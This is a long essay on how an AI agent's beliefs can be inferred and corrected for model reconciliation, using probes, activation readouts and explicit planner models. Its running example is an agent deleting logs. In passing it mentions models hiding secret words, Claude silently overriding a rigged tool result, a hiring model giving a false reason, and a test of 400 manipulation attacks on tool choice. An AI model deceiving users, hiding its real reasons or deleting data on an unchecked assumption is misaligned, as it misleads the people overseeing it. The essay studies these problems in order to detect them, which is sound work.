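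Sreedharan and colleagues first tried this with simulated users, whose models differed from the robot's in up to three settings. A decision tree, which predicts by working through a series of yes-or-no questions, learned to predict the labels from a few hundred examples. The researchers then recruited 45 people online for the warehouse task and excluded seven who had found nothing puzzling in the robot's first, unexplained trip. For the other 38, the decision tree scored 0.935 in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains the tree on part of the data and tests it on the rest. Always guessing "understandable" might also score fairly well, because most steps in such a trip are unremarkable.

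The tree's more telling prediction was that the inspection rule alone would be enough to explain the detour, because people who heard the rule could work out that the box must be fragile. Under the standard theory, the robot would have stated both facts. Because the program learned from users' reactions, it picked up an inference they made that nobody had put into a model of them.

### Turning the method round

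The same method could be reversed to predict the agent's reactions. An observer would add sentences to the agent's context, record what the agent does, and learn which sentences change which actions. To explain the deletion, a program would search for the smallest set of sentences that makes the agent copy the folder first. If adding "the backup is off" is enough, the plan apparently depended on the backup. The data would be easier to collect than with people, since an operator can run the same agent thousands of times from the same starting point.

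But the warehouse robot took its messages from its own written model, which a language-model agent lacks. The robot also only needed the user to stop being puzzled. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that their method doesn't require the messages to be true, and they find its resemblance to lying troubling. A user who asks about the agent wants to know what it took to be true, which a table of sentences and reactions doesn't quite show. For example, the agent might abandon a deletion whenever anyone mentions the folder again, simply because a reminder looks like a warning.

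To count as evidence of a belief, a reaction should be consistent with the agent's other kinds of response. An observer should be able to infer the belief from the agent's reports and then predict its decisions, or infer it from the decisions and predict the reports. Smolin and Wilder designed their experiment to test this.

### Sixteen requests and one hidden number

Smolin and Wilder chose problems in which a decision depends on one uncertain yes-or-no fact. In the medical problems, the fact is whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, and the model sees a short profile from a US health survey. Other problems come from Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. The model reads a game transcript and judges whether a certain player is a werewolf. In the scientific problems, it reads about two versions of a survey experiment and judges whether the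 first produced a higher average response.

Each domain has 500 cases, and for each case the researchers put 16 separate requests to the model. In three, the model states how likely the fact is, as a number, on a five-point verbal scale, or by choosing among five ranges. In another, it makes a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. In the remaining twelve, it makes a decision with stated stakes. Four of these give a threshold of 5, 10, 20 or 33.3 percent (for example, "screen if the probability is at least 20 percent"), four offer a bet, and four specify how much worse it is to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one. Each threshold has a matching bet and a matching comparison of the two errors, so anyone who simply maximises the expected payoff should decide the same way in all three versions.

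The analysis supposes that a single hidden number, z, lies behind all 16 responses to a case. It stands for the model's degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that the fact holds. For a yes-or-no decision, the chance of a yes is given by

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β × logit(z), with β greater than 0

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. (This α has nothing to do with the one in the warehouse.) Each kind of decision has its own α and β, which stay the same for every case in the domain, while z changes from case to case. A large β means that the model switches sharply from no to yes as its belief rises. It is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −α/β, so this ratio reveals the threshold the model uses in practice, whatever the prompt told it to use. The numerical probability that the model reports should scatter around z, which ties the hidden number to the ordinary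 scale of probabilities.

Smolin and Wilder deliberately used a simple formula in which a higher z can only make a yes more likely. With a complicated enough decoding rule, one real number could encode any pattern of responses, so a good fit would be meaningless.

They set aside a fifth of the cases for testing and estimated α and β on the rest. For each test case, the program was given only the model's three reports of likelihood, inferred z from them, and predicted the 13 decisions. It then inferred z from the decisions alone and predicted the reports.

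### A patient with a belief of 0.3

Suppose z is 0.3 for one patient, so the model gives a 30 percent chance of kidney disease. This belief should determine the matched decisions.

| Form of the request | Threshold of 20 percent | Threshold of 33.3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Stated threshold | 30 is above 20: screen | 30 is below 33.3: don't screen |
| Bet that loses 1 point if the patient is healthy | Win 4 if sick: 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = +0.5, accept | Win 2 if sick: 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1, decline |
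| Stated costs, with a needless screening costing 1 | Missed case costs 4: expected cost 1.2 without screening, 0.7 with it, so screen | Missed case costs 2: expected cost 0.6 without screening, 0.7 with it, so don't screen |

The answer should also be yes at the thresholds of 5 and 10 percent, so an observer can predict nine yeses and three noes from this one number. An observer can also infer the belief from the answers. If a model answers yes at 20 percent and no at 33.3 percent, its belief probably lies between the two, and any probability it reports when asked should also fall in that range.

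Real responses contain noise, which the formula allows for. If the model's own threshold matches the one in the prompt, the formula becomes

logit Pr(yes) = β × (logit(0.3) − logit(threshold))

The difference in brackets is 0.539 for the lower threshold and −0.154 for the higher one, since logit(0.3) is −0.847, logit(0.2) is −1.386 and logit(1/3) is −0.693. With β at 1, the model outputs yes 63 percent of the time at the lower threshold and 46 percent at the higher one, so its decisions are weak evidence of its belief. With β at 20, the figures are over 99.9 percent and about 4 percent.

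### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder mainly measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. The most capable of the nine language models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in their responses. Weak models scored much lower. Their decisions followed z only loosely, and they often applied different thresholds to requests that should have been equivalent, for instance by recommending a bet only at a higher probability. These differences had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

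In a harder test, the researchers fitted the formula on two domains and two of the three ways of stating the stakes, then used it to predict decisions in the third domain with the stakes stated the third way. The predictions for strong models were still accurate. This is encouraging for the log folder case because an observer who doesn't have 500 similar servers on which to fit α and β might be able to reuse values fitted elsewhere. But the test covered only decisions whose stakes were explicit in the prompt, unlike those in a request to free up disk space.

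For the best models, the reported probability alone recovered over 90 percent of the predictive performance, measured as concordance above chance, that the program achieved with all the other responses. So a user with a strong model may be able to ask only how likely it is that the backup is running, instead of making 16 requests. This is consistent with the poor record of stated reasons, because a model's reported probability can match its beliefs even when its stated reasons for acting are wrong.

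Some of the coherence probably comes from the requests. Each one tells the model to reason before answering, and twelve of them supply a rule for turning a probability into a decision. A capable model can write down an estimate and apply the rule, so the experiment partly measures whether it reaches a similar estimate each time. An interpretationist would call such a consistent estimate a belief. However, agents seldom receive such a rule, and Smolin and Wilder leave tasks with more than one decision to future work. They also found that evidence from a different run of the same model generally predicted less well, so an observer should put questions to the same instance that proposed the deletion.

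### Someone has to name the fact

Each of the 16 requests names the fact it is about, so the experimenters never have to find that fact. In the log folder case, somebody has to think of the backup before they can ask about it, which is most of the work. A program that compares two planning files, however, will find the difference even if neither side suspected it.

Questioning an agent can also reveal a belief that played no part in its plan. Suppose the agent considers old logs worthless, so it would delete a folder of them whether or not a backup existed. When the user asks how likely it is that a backup covers the folder, the agent answers 90 percent, and it recommends bets at matching odds. It passes Smolin and Wilder's test for having a coherent belief about the backup, but it would still be false to say that it deleted the folder because of that belief. The problem hardly arises with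 kidney screening, where the decision obviously depends on how likely the patient is to be ill.

The interpretationist can reply that relevance is also a matter of prediction. The agent's belief about the backup is relevant to the deletion if changing that belief changes the agent's choice, and an observer can test a list of candidate facts this way. The list might come from the assumptions the agent has stated, from the user's worries, or from another language model asked what could go wrong. The warehouse study also relied on a ready-made list of seven messages.

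This is a good reply for facts that somebody can think of, although testing them may take a while. An agent may be willing to delete the folder if either the backup is running or nobody needs the logs. Denying one of these doesn't change its decision, so the observer has to test them together. Ten candidate facts have 1,024 possible combinations. As with stated assumptions, the fact that matters may also be missing from the list.

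### The same action from different beliefs and goals

An agent's choices depend on what it wants and what it believes. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines wanting and believing in terms of each other. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. On this account, behaviour is evidence for a belief and a desire together, and different pairs can fit the same action.

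The log folder shows how far apart the pairs can be. Let p be the agent's degree of belief that a copy of the logs exists, and let V be how bad it would be, by the agent's standards, to lose them for good. Making a copy first has a small cost, c. An agent that minimises expected cost will delete the folder straight away when

(1 − p) × V < c

The delete command shows only that the product on the left is small. With c set to 1, two very different agents give the same command.

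| Agent | p | V | Expected loss from deleting at once | After learning that no copy exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts on the backup | 0.99 | 50 | 0.5: deletes | 50: copies first |
| Hardly cares about the logs | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45: deletes | 0.5: still deletes |

Sreedharan and colleagues describe an earlier method that had this problem with people. It inferred users' beliefs about how a system works from the way they operated it, which required assuming that the user and the robot had the same goals. Smolin and Wilder get round the problem by stating the stakes in most of their requests, but some ambiguity remains. If a model puts an event at 60 percent but refuses a bet on it that wins two points or loses one, it may believe the event is unlikely, or it may dislike betting. Smolin and Wilder concede that caution about risk could make such behaviour rational. Adding a second hidden number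 for each case barely improved their predictions, but that doesn't rule out a general dislike of bets, because a preference that stays the same from case to case would already show up in α.

An interpretationist would answer that nobody should infer a belief from one action. The observer should change what the agent has reason to believe while keeping its goals fixed, as in the last column of the table. The user's instructions help to determine those goals. Goldstein and Levinstein think that goals that come from the user complicate attempts to credit agents with desires of their own, but such goals help with model reconciliation because the user already knows what they asked for. However, the instruction "free up disk space" doesn't specify how bad it would be to lose the logs.

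The observer also has to be careful about how the agent gets the new information. A user who tells the agent that the backup is off also reveals that they care about the logs. An agent that had regarded the logs as rubbish might now copy the folder, and the user would wrongly conclude that it had been counting on the backup. Letting the agent find the same fact in the output of a routine status check would be a cleaner test, because that output gives no hint of what the user wants.

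An observer can keep attributing a belief to an agent whose behaviour doesn't fit it by inventing a goal that explains the mismatch. If the agent's answers are inconsistent, the observer can always say that it knows the truth and is telling each user what they want to hear. Lederman and Mahowald's criteria limit such explanations, because a goal added only after seeing the behaviour is no better than saying that an apple falls because it wants to. The goal of pleasing the user has to predict something new, such as which answer the agent will give to a user with the opposite opinion.

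Two different combinations of beliefs and goals might still predict the same behaviour in every possible situation. An interpretationist can say that there is then no further fact about which combination is correct, and it is hard to see what a user would lose by accepting that. It is more worrying when two combinations predict the same behaviour in every situation anyone has tested but different behaviour in the next one. According to *Grokking the intentional stance*, a LessWrong post, an account of an agent's beliefs and goals that is meant to hold in unfamiliar situations should match the processes that produce its behaviour as closely as possible. That requires assumptions about how the agent works inside, which Dennett's view, meant to apply to an agent "whatever its innards", was supposed to make unnecessary.

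## The view that an agent's model is what can be read from its activations

An agent's command to delete the log folder is the result of a computation, and anything that influenced the command did so through that computation. Some philosophers and computer scientists therefore look for an agent's beliefs inside the network. They hold that a belief is an internal state that carries information about the world and guides action, a view called representationalism. If the agent assumed the backup worked, its activations should contain a representation of a working backup, and the command should depend on it. That representation would take the place of the line in the planner's file, regardless of what the agent writes about itself.

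### Why look inside

Reading an agent's activations might help to separate its beliefs from its goals, which is hard to do from behaviour. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) treats a belief as an informational state separate from any motivational state. An agent that relies on the backup and one that considers the logs worthless give the same command, but they should differ in the state that represents the backup. However, the paper tested only what models wrote. Its models, tiny by today's standards, gave consistent answers to reworded questions less than 70 percent of the time.

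Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that researchers should look for a language model's beliefs in its internal states. The usual ways of finding out what people believe, such as offering them bets, work badly on a language model because it can't collect winnings. However, researchers can record every activation, change a single number and run the model again from the same starting point. The first point is now weaker, since Smolin and Wilder found that strong models respond quite coherently to hypothetical bets, but the second still holds. A model that screens job applicants could reject someone because of their race and give a respectable reason, and the real reason might be detectable only in its internal states.

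Sceptics object that a language model has no beliefs because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein think this confuses what training rewards with how the model succeeds. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet people keep track of the truth about many things because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small predictor trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. To build one for the backup, a researcher would run the agent on several hundred servers, some with a working backup and some without, and record the activations just before each command. Each recording is a list of numbers, h₁, h₂ and so on. The researcher labels it 1 if the backup works and 0 if it doesn't. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and converts the total s into a probability:

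s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The language model itself doesn't change.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers. Suppose there are only two, and training settles on s = 2h₁ − h₂ − 1.

| Server | h₁ | h₂ | Backup | s | Probe's probability that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
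| Training, A | 2 | 1 | Works | 2 | 0.88 |
| Training, B | 3 | 2 | Works | 3 | 0.95 |
| Training, C | 0 | 1 | Off | −2 | 0.12 |
| Training, D | 1 | 3 | Off | −2 | 0.12 |
| Test, E | 1.5 | 0.5 | Works | 1.5 | 0.82 |

Only server E counts as evidence, because the probe may simply have memorised the other four.

A flexible probe that scores well even on new servers might be working out the state of the backup from scattered details that the agent never put together. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which the same kind of probe has to learn labels that the model can't know anything about. For example, they could toss a coin once for each server name and train a probe to predict the result from the activations. If the original probe is right about the backup 90 percent of the time, but the coin-toss probe scores 88 percent on new runs with the same servers, then this kind of probe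 is good at attaching arbitrary labels to names, and the 90 percent is weak evidence about the agent. A coin-toss score of 55 percent would make the 90 percent more convincing.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used a different control in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* They trained linear probes to read hidden facts about a game, such as an opponent's card, from a model's middle layers just before it chose a move. They then trained predictors of the same linear form on the raw information in the prompt. The predictors came close to the probes only at estimating how often an opponent plays each action, which takes little more than counting past moves. They stayed near chance on the opponent's type and the game's equilibrium, which take more reasoning. So the probes were reading the result of reasoning the network had already done.

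The best-known early success involved the board game Othello. Researchers trained a small network on lists of moves without showing it a board, and by 2023 probes could recover the positions of the pieces from its activations. Herrmann and Levinstein mention this work as a reason for optimism about reading beliefs, but they think beliefs are harder because it is much less clear what a network should do with a belief than with a board position.

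### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal state is belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the readout is mostly correct about things the model can be expected to know. This excludes states that track the truth too poorly to explain the model's success. But in any practical set of test sentences, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to confirm online or being believed by most Westerners. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined a kind of probe that had scored over 80 percent on common facts. Its training data contained sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but none like "Paris is not the capital of France". When they tested it on negated sentences, its score fell to between 40 and 60 percent, even after training on other negated sentences.

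Coherence requires the readout to respect logic and meaning. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup". This excludes readouts that respond to wording. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so a coherent readout can't mark both claims as false. However, a readout of what most Westerners believe could also pass, since those beliefs may be roughly coherent.

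A uniform readout works the same way across subjects, so a readout that works for the sizes of numbers but not the locations of cities is not uniform. There is some evidence against uniformity in language models. In one study, the direction in the activations that separated true from false sentences about cities differed even between affirmative and negated sentences. A uniform readout could also measure something other than belief, such as how familiar a claim is.

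Finally, the model has to use the state as one would use a belief. Researchers can test this by changing the activations. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain, and someone shifts its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that state. This criterion excludes information that is present in the network but has no effect. On its own, it would also count goals and tone of voice as beliefs, since they affect what a model writes too. Researchers also may not know what effect to look for, because an honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs but use them differently.

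For model reconciliation, it matters most whether the agent uses what it represents when it chooses an action. An agent might represent the backup accurately and still delete the folder only because it regards old logs as rubbish. Shifting the activations that represent the backup towards "off" would reveal this, because the agent would still delete the folder. The shift also adds no text to the context, so it doesn't hint to the agent that the user cares about the logs.

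### Readouts that produce words

A probe returns a number for a question that somebody chose in advance. Several newer readouts return words.

One is the Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in 2026. It finds the words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later on. A small change to the activations in one layer changes the network's final layer, and a table of numbers called the Jacobian relates the two changes. As *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains, the researchers calculate this table at many positions in a thousand texts and take the average, J. For an activation h, the readout is

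word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here norm rescales the result, W is the table the model uses to turn its final layer into a score for each word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the words by probability gives a ranked list. Because J is an average, the list reflects what the activation tends to make the model write in general, not just in the current text.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports experiments on whether the model uses what the lens reads. When given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answered 8, and the lens showed "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language, continent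 and currency. But much of what a model does doesn't depend on these patterns. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", Claude misidentified the language of a Spanish passage but still continued it in fluent Spanish.

The basic lens reads only single tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that it is most informative in the intermediate layers, roughly 38 to 92 percent of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the lens showed "backup" just before the delete command, the user would know that the agent's calculation involved a backup, but not whether the agent believed it was running.

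An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations and a question about them, and answers in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million examples. These included questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that required predicting the words before or after the activations. They tested the oracles on models that would hint at a secret word but never state it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading activations. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrong and are not trained to express doubt.

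Natural language autoencoders describe an activation without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. The researchers measure success as

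variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 1 means the second copy reconstructed every activation exactly, and 0 means it did no better than always predicting the mean. The autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

One case comes close to what model reconciliation needs. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem to solve with a tool they had rigged to return 492. Claude reported the correct answer, 491, and didn't mention the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Claude had already calculated 491 while reading the question and relied on that result. A separate method, which traces influences through the network, supported this. Anyone who knew only that Claude had used the tool would have wrongly assumed that the answer came from it.

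### Could a description be the agent's side of the comparison?

These descriptions are already in the user's language, and one from an autoencoder may include a backup that nobody thought to ask about. But the user needs to know whether a description is true of the agent before comparing it with their own view.

Training an autoencoder rewards descriptions from which the second copy can rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false details. For example, according to one description, a text on Korean historical records mentioned a particular chronicle, but it didn't. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable, as were claims that recurred at several nearby points in the text. Deleting a true claim usually made the rebuilt activation worse than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single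 claim was true. This is a problem for model reconciliation, which depends on details. An autoencoder tends to be right that a text is about server maintenance, but it is often wrong about details such as whether the nightly backup covers a particular folder.

Asking an oracle the same question several times helps identify reliable answers. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle for a model's secret word, and single answers were right 46.6 percent of the time. When they took ten answers and accepted a word only if at least eight agreed, 94.3 percent of the accepted words were right, but only 19.4 percent of cases produced that much agreement. An oracle used this way would usually give the user no answer, but that is better than a confident guess when an agent is about to delete something.

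Researchers can also edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of an activation from a half-written poem and changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, along with related words. They rebuilt an activation from each version of the description and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. The procedure is similar to editing a planner's file and running the planner again, except that the planner uses every edit.

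In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic problem. A language model that reads another model's activations may just reconstruct the original text and answer from its own knowledge. On six kinds of question from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses, a Llama model trained to read activations averaged 64 percent, as did an ordinary copy that saw only the text. When Li and colleagues gave the two models different knowledge, the reader often reported its own instead of the other model's. In the log folder case, a reader that has learned that servers usually have backups might report that the agent is relying on one, even if the agent gave no weight to backups. Li and colleagues' experiment is also a good way to test any such reader before relying on it.

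### Right about the server, wrong about the agent

Even a probe that passes its control tasks can base its output on information that the agent does not use. Suppose the backup on the user's server is off. The agent has seen a status page that lists the backup as active and a file list in which the newest copy is three weeks old. It relies on the status page and proposes to delete the folder. But its activations also encode the date, and the probe learned in training that old copies usually mean a broken backup, so the probe reports that the backup is probably off. The user thinks so too. A program that compares the probe's report with the user's belief finds no disagreement, and the agent deletes the only copy of the logs.

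The probe was trained to predict the true state of the backup, and it did. Sobotka and colleagues interpret the internal beliefs in their study as "the most accurate information linearly decodable at the point of action selection", which they note need not match what philosophers mean by belief. This interpretation suits their purpose of finding out how well models use the information they have. In model reconciliation, however, the user needs to find the agent's mistakes.

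Choosing the probe that best predicts the true state can hide an agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent acts on a false view of the backup on 200 of 1,000 servers. A probe that reads the agent's view perfectly will match the true state on the other 800 and score 80 percent. A second probe also picks up clues that the agent ignored, so it gets 120 of the remaining 200 right and scores 92 percent. A researcher who chooses the second probe for its accuracy will miss 120 of the agent's 200 mistakes.

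Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion has a similar bias, which is deliberate. Someone interpreting an unknown language has to assume at first that its speakers are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Herrmann and Levinstein think research on models should start the same way and leave the detection of systematically false beliefs for later. The philosopher Harding requires that a representation be capable of misrepresenting, which they consider redundant because anything that can mark claims as true can mark a false claim as true. That is right about representations in general, but a user needs evidence that this particular probe will reveal the agent's error when there is one.

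### How to train a probe to find mistakes

Researchers can get that evidence by deceiving the agent. They control what it sees, so they can forge the status page on half the servers and check whether the probe's output matches the agent's mistake or the true state of the backup. But a probe could pass this test just by detecting the status page's contents in the activations, so the researchers also need cases in which the agent sees the page and doesn't trust it.

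The agent's behaviour can help identify those cases. Suppose each server has a folder of valuable files and a folder of rubbish. If the agent copies the valuable files before deleting them, the researchers label it as believing the backup is off. If it deletes them straight away, they label it as believing the backup is on. They then test whether the probe gives the same reading when the agent is about to delete the rubbish, which it would do in either case. A probe that has only learned to detect an upcoming deletion will fail. The labels depend on the agent caring about the valuable files, so this design relies on some of the assumptions used to infer beliefs from behaviour.

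Alternatively, the researchers could train the probe on sentences about cities, numbers and animals instead of backups, looking for a general direction for truth, and then apply it to "a backup covers this folder". This probe could not have learned which clues predict a broken backup, so if it marks the sentence as true on a server without a backup, the mistake is more likely to be the agent's. The design works only if the same direction tracks truth across topics, which has been a problem even for sentences about cities.

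The Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders are less exposed to this problem because they aren't trained to predict which facts are true. Researchers can test them on falsehoods they have planted. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) does this with the lens.

### One question at a time

A probe detects only what it was built to detect, so somebody has to think of the possible mistake first, as with questioning the agent. Building a probe also takes more work than asking. Autoencoders don't require anyone to think of the mistake in advance, but they produce about 500 tokens of text for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, and an agent working on a server can easily exceed that in an afternoon. The user would have to choose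 which moments to examine, perhaps just those before a deletion.

All these methods also need access to the model's internals. Sobotka and colleagues used open-weight models for their probes because companies don't give outsiders the activations of models such as GPT-5. Someone who uses an agent through a company's website has to rely on the company to build a readout, run it at the right moment and report the result honestly.

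## The view that an explicit model should be kept outside the language model

On this view, developers should write an explicit model of the task and store it in ordinary software, where the user can compare it with their own model, instead of looking for the agent's model in its statements, behaviour or activations. A user who can't see an agent's activations could still read a file kept next to the agent.

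### The case for writing it down

Searching for the agent's model assumes that it has a definite one. Some evidence suggests that the world models inside networks are incoherent, in which case even a perfect readout would be incoherent too. A model written down outside the network doesn't have to be discovered, and it can serve the same purpose as a bank's ledger. A clerk may misremember a customer's balance, but this doesn't matter much as long as payments depend on the ledger. If the ledger is wrong, the customer can point to the entry and have the bank correct it.

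*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) applies this idea to agents in general. It lists seven things an agent needs to represent, including what each tool requires and does, how the environment responds, what the agent itself can't do, and what the user wants. Current agents hold parts of each in prompts, weights, stored notes and program code, where they are hard to inspect or update. The paper proposes a written form for each, such as a PDDL description of the tools. Explanations could then again be true or false of an explicit model, the user and the agent would share a vocabulary, and a program could check a correction by replanning.

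### A robot with three written models

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center and their colleagues built such a system for *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*. Their robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm that helps people with severe motor impairments do everyday tasks. The user steers the arm, and the software offers to complete actions such as grasping a cup.

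The robot has an object database of the kinds of things it can recognise, a world model of the particular objects it has located, and an action model that contains the preconditions of each action. The software uses these to work out which actions are available, which are blocked, and what is blocking them.

The researchers wait for a question such as "Why can't you grasp the cup?" rather than writing down the user's model in advance. A language model picks out the action and the object, then looks for them in the robot's models in a fixed order. The robot reports one of five divergences, depending on where the search ends.

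| What the user assumes about the robot | Example | Where the search ends |
|---|---|---|
| It recognises this kind of object | The user asks for a toy pineapple, which isn't in the database | Object database |
| It can't do something that it can do (a "false divergence") | The user asks why it can't grasp an apple, but the grasp is available | Available actions |
| It has located this object | The user asks for a purple mug that the robot hasn't detected | World model |
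| It can do this now | The user asks it to pour from a thermos it isn't holding | Blocked actions, which include the missing precondition |
| It has learned this action | The user asks it to cut an apple | Neither list of actions |

The user can accept the explanation or contradict it. If they reply "But the microwave is open!", the language model translates this into the planner's notation and overwrites the entry for the microwave, and the software recalculates the available actions. If the robot has missed an object, the language model, which can also process images, looks for it in the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, the software adds the object to the world model anyway, and the user steers the arm towards it to supply its position. Users can't teach the robot new kinds of objects or new skills, because adding these usually takes an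 expert.

The experimenters tried the system on the real robot in two short sequences. It answered every question correctly, and after they corrected it, it offered and carried out two grasps that had been blocked. They also ran 40 test cases three times each on a simulated copy. The system was right in 100 percent of cases about undetected objects and 78.8 percent of cases about unmet preconditions, and 78.1 percent of its suggestions for recovering were correct. A model given the camera image and a general description of the robot, but not the robot's own models, did considerably worse on all three. So the explanations depended on the robot's own models, not just on common sense. The researchers haven't yet tested the system with its intended users.

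The log folder needs this kind of correction, but the robot accepts it from the user without checking. A user who is wrong about the microwave will overwrite a correct entry.

### Facts and goals on the user's side

The proposal by Moorman and colleagues goes further in one respect, since it also represents the user's knowledge as a set of facts. Their aim is to find explanations that minimise

d(what the robot does, what the human predicts it will do) + d(what the human does, what the robot predicts they will do)

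where d measures how far apart two courses of action are. If the conversation shows that the robot's set lacks a fact, a language model rewrites the robot's PDDL model and a planner computes a new plan. The robot then states the change, and the human repeats it back.

Moorman and colleagues propose an experiment but report no results. In it, each side starts with facts that are correct but incomplete, so reconciliation only requires adding facts. The log folder case instead requires removing a false fact, which the wheelchair robot can do.

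A written model can also be wrong about what the user wants. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) give the example of a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, a request that states only part of the customer's goal. The customer expects the chatbot to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it pays at once from the current account and triggers overdraft fees.

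Sikes and Sreedharan generated 500 planning problems to test whether language models could find the missing part. They removed some goals from the robot's model and added false facts about the starting state to the user's model. The language models received both models in PDDL, along with the plan the user expected. None asked a question unless told to. Their questions went to another language model, which was given the true goals and played the user.

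Asking questions raised the share of BlocksWorld problems in which Gemma identified exactly the right goals from 11 to 47 percent, but with the same prompts, Qwen's share on the Rovers problems fell from 43 to 32 percent. After Qwen asked questions, about 41 percent of its answers included goals the user didn't have, up from about 10 percent. These mixed results were partly due to the simulated user, which sometimes gave false answers and sometimes just listed the goals. Still, having both models in writing did not ensure that a language model could work out what was missing from one of them.

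### Records of what an agent believes

A wheelchair robot performs a limited set of tasks. For agents with more varied work, several researchers propose a more modest record of the agent's beliefs and the reasons for changing them.

Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, built an explicit model around a small language model. The program stores each claim with a confidence score and a source, and logs every change. It can output "I was wrong about X" only if the log contains a matching change. This worked in every case because the design guarantees it. In the log folder case, the user could trace the admission to a specific edit, though the new entry might still be false.

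Cochinescu also has a rule for deciding when to believe the user. The program accepts a correction to a stored belief if its confidence in that belief is below 0.75 or if its document store supports the correction. It accepted 44 percent of true corrections and 15 percent of false ones. The language model had only half a billion parameters, and several of the planned checks failed. A server agent might do better with the same rule, because it can often check the user's claim by querying the backup software.

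Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, are more concerned with manipulation. In their design, a language model proposes a change to a graph of beliefs, a program checks the evidence, and only then does the change take effect. One of the checks is

mismatch = (1 − quality of the evidence) × pressure

where pressure is the higher of two scores, one for cues such as urgency or appeals to authority and one for signs that several sources are acting together. An urgent message that the backup is fine, with evidence quality 0.2 and pressure 0.9, has a mismatch of 0.72. A routine status report with 0.9 and 0.1 has a mismatch of 0.01.

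In a prototype test with 400 attacks, GPT-4o mini chose the attacker's tool in 6.5 percent of cases, and the graph check blocked all of them. A simple list of trusted tools did equally well, so the test doesn't show that the belief record was needed. Li and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and acknowledge the objection that an extra layer of beliefs may be brittle and accumulate errors.

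Upreti and colleagues want a symbolic component to retract beliefs when new information contradicts them. They note that current agents can instead paraphrase a tool's result until it seems to agree with what came before. Their component would follow AGM, a theory of rational belief change named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. AGM requires changing as little as possible to accommodate new information. Suppose the record contains "the backup is running" and "if the backup is running, the logs have a copy". If the agent learns that the logs have no copy, the component has to retract at least one of these beliefs, but logic alone doesn't determine which.

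According to *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, AGM assumes complete deference to new information and doesn't record where a belief came from. A program that followed it strictly would accept every mistaken correction from a user. Cochinescu's sources and acceptance rule address both problems, at least in a small implemented system. Upreti and colleagues offer only a proposal and report no experiments.

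### Does the record determine the action?

Software can compute an agent's action from a written record, as a planner does. Alternatively, the language model can choose the action after reading the record as one more piece of text in its context.

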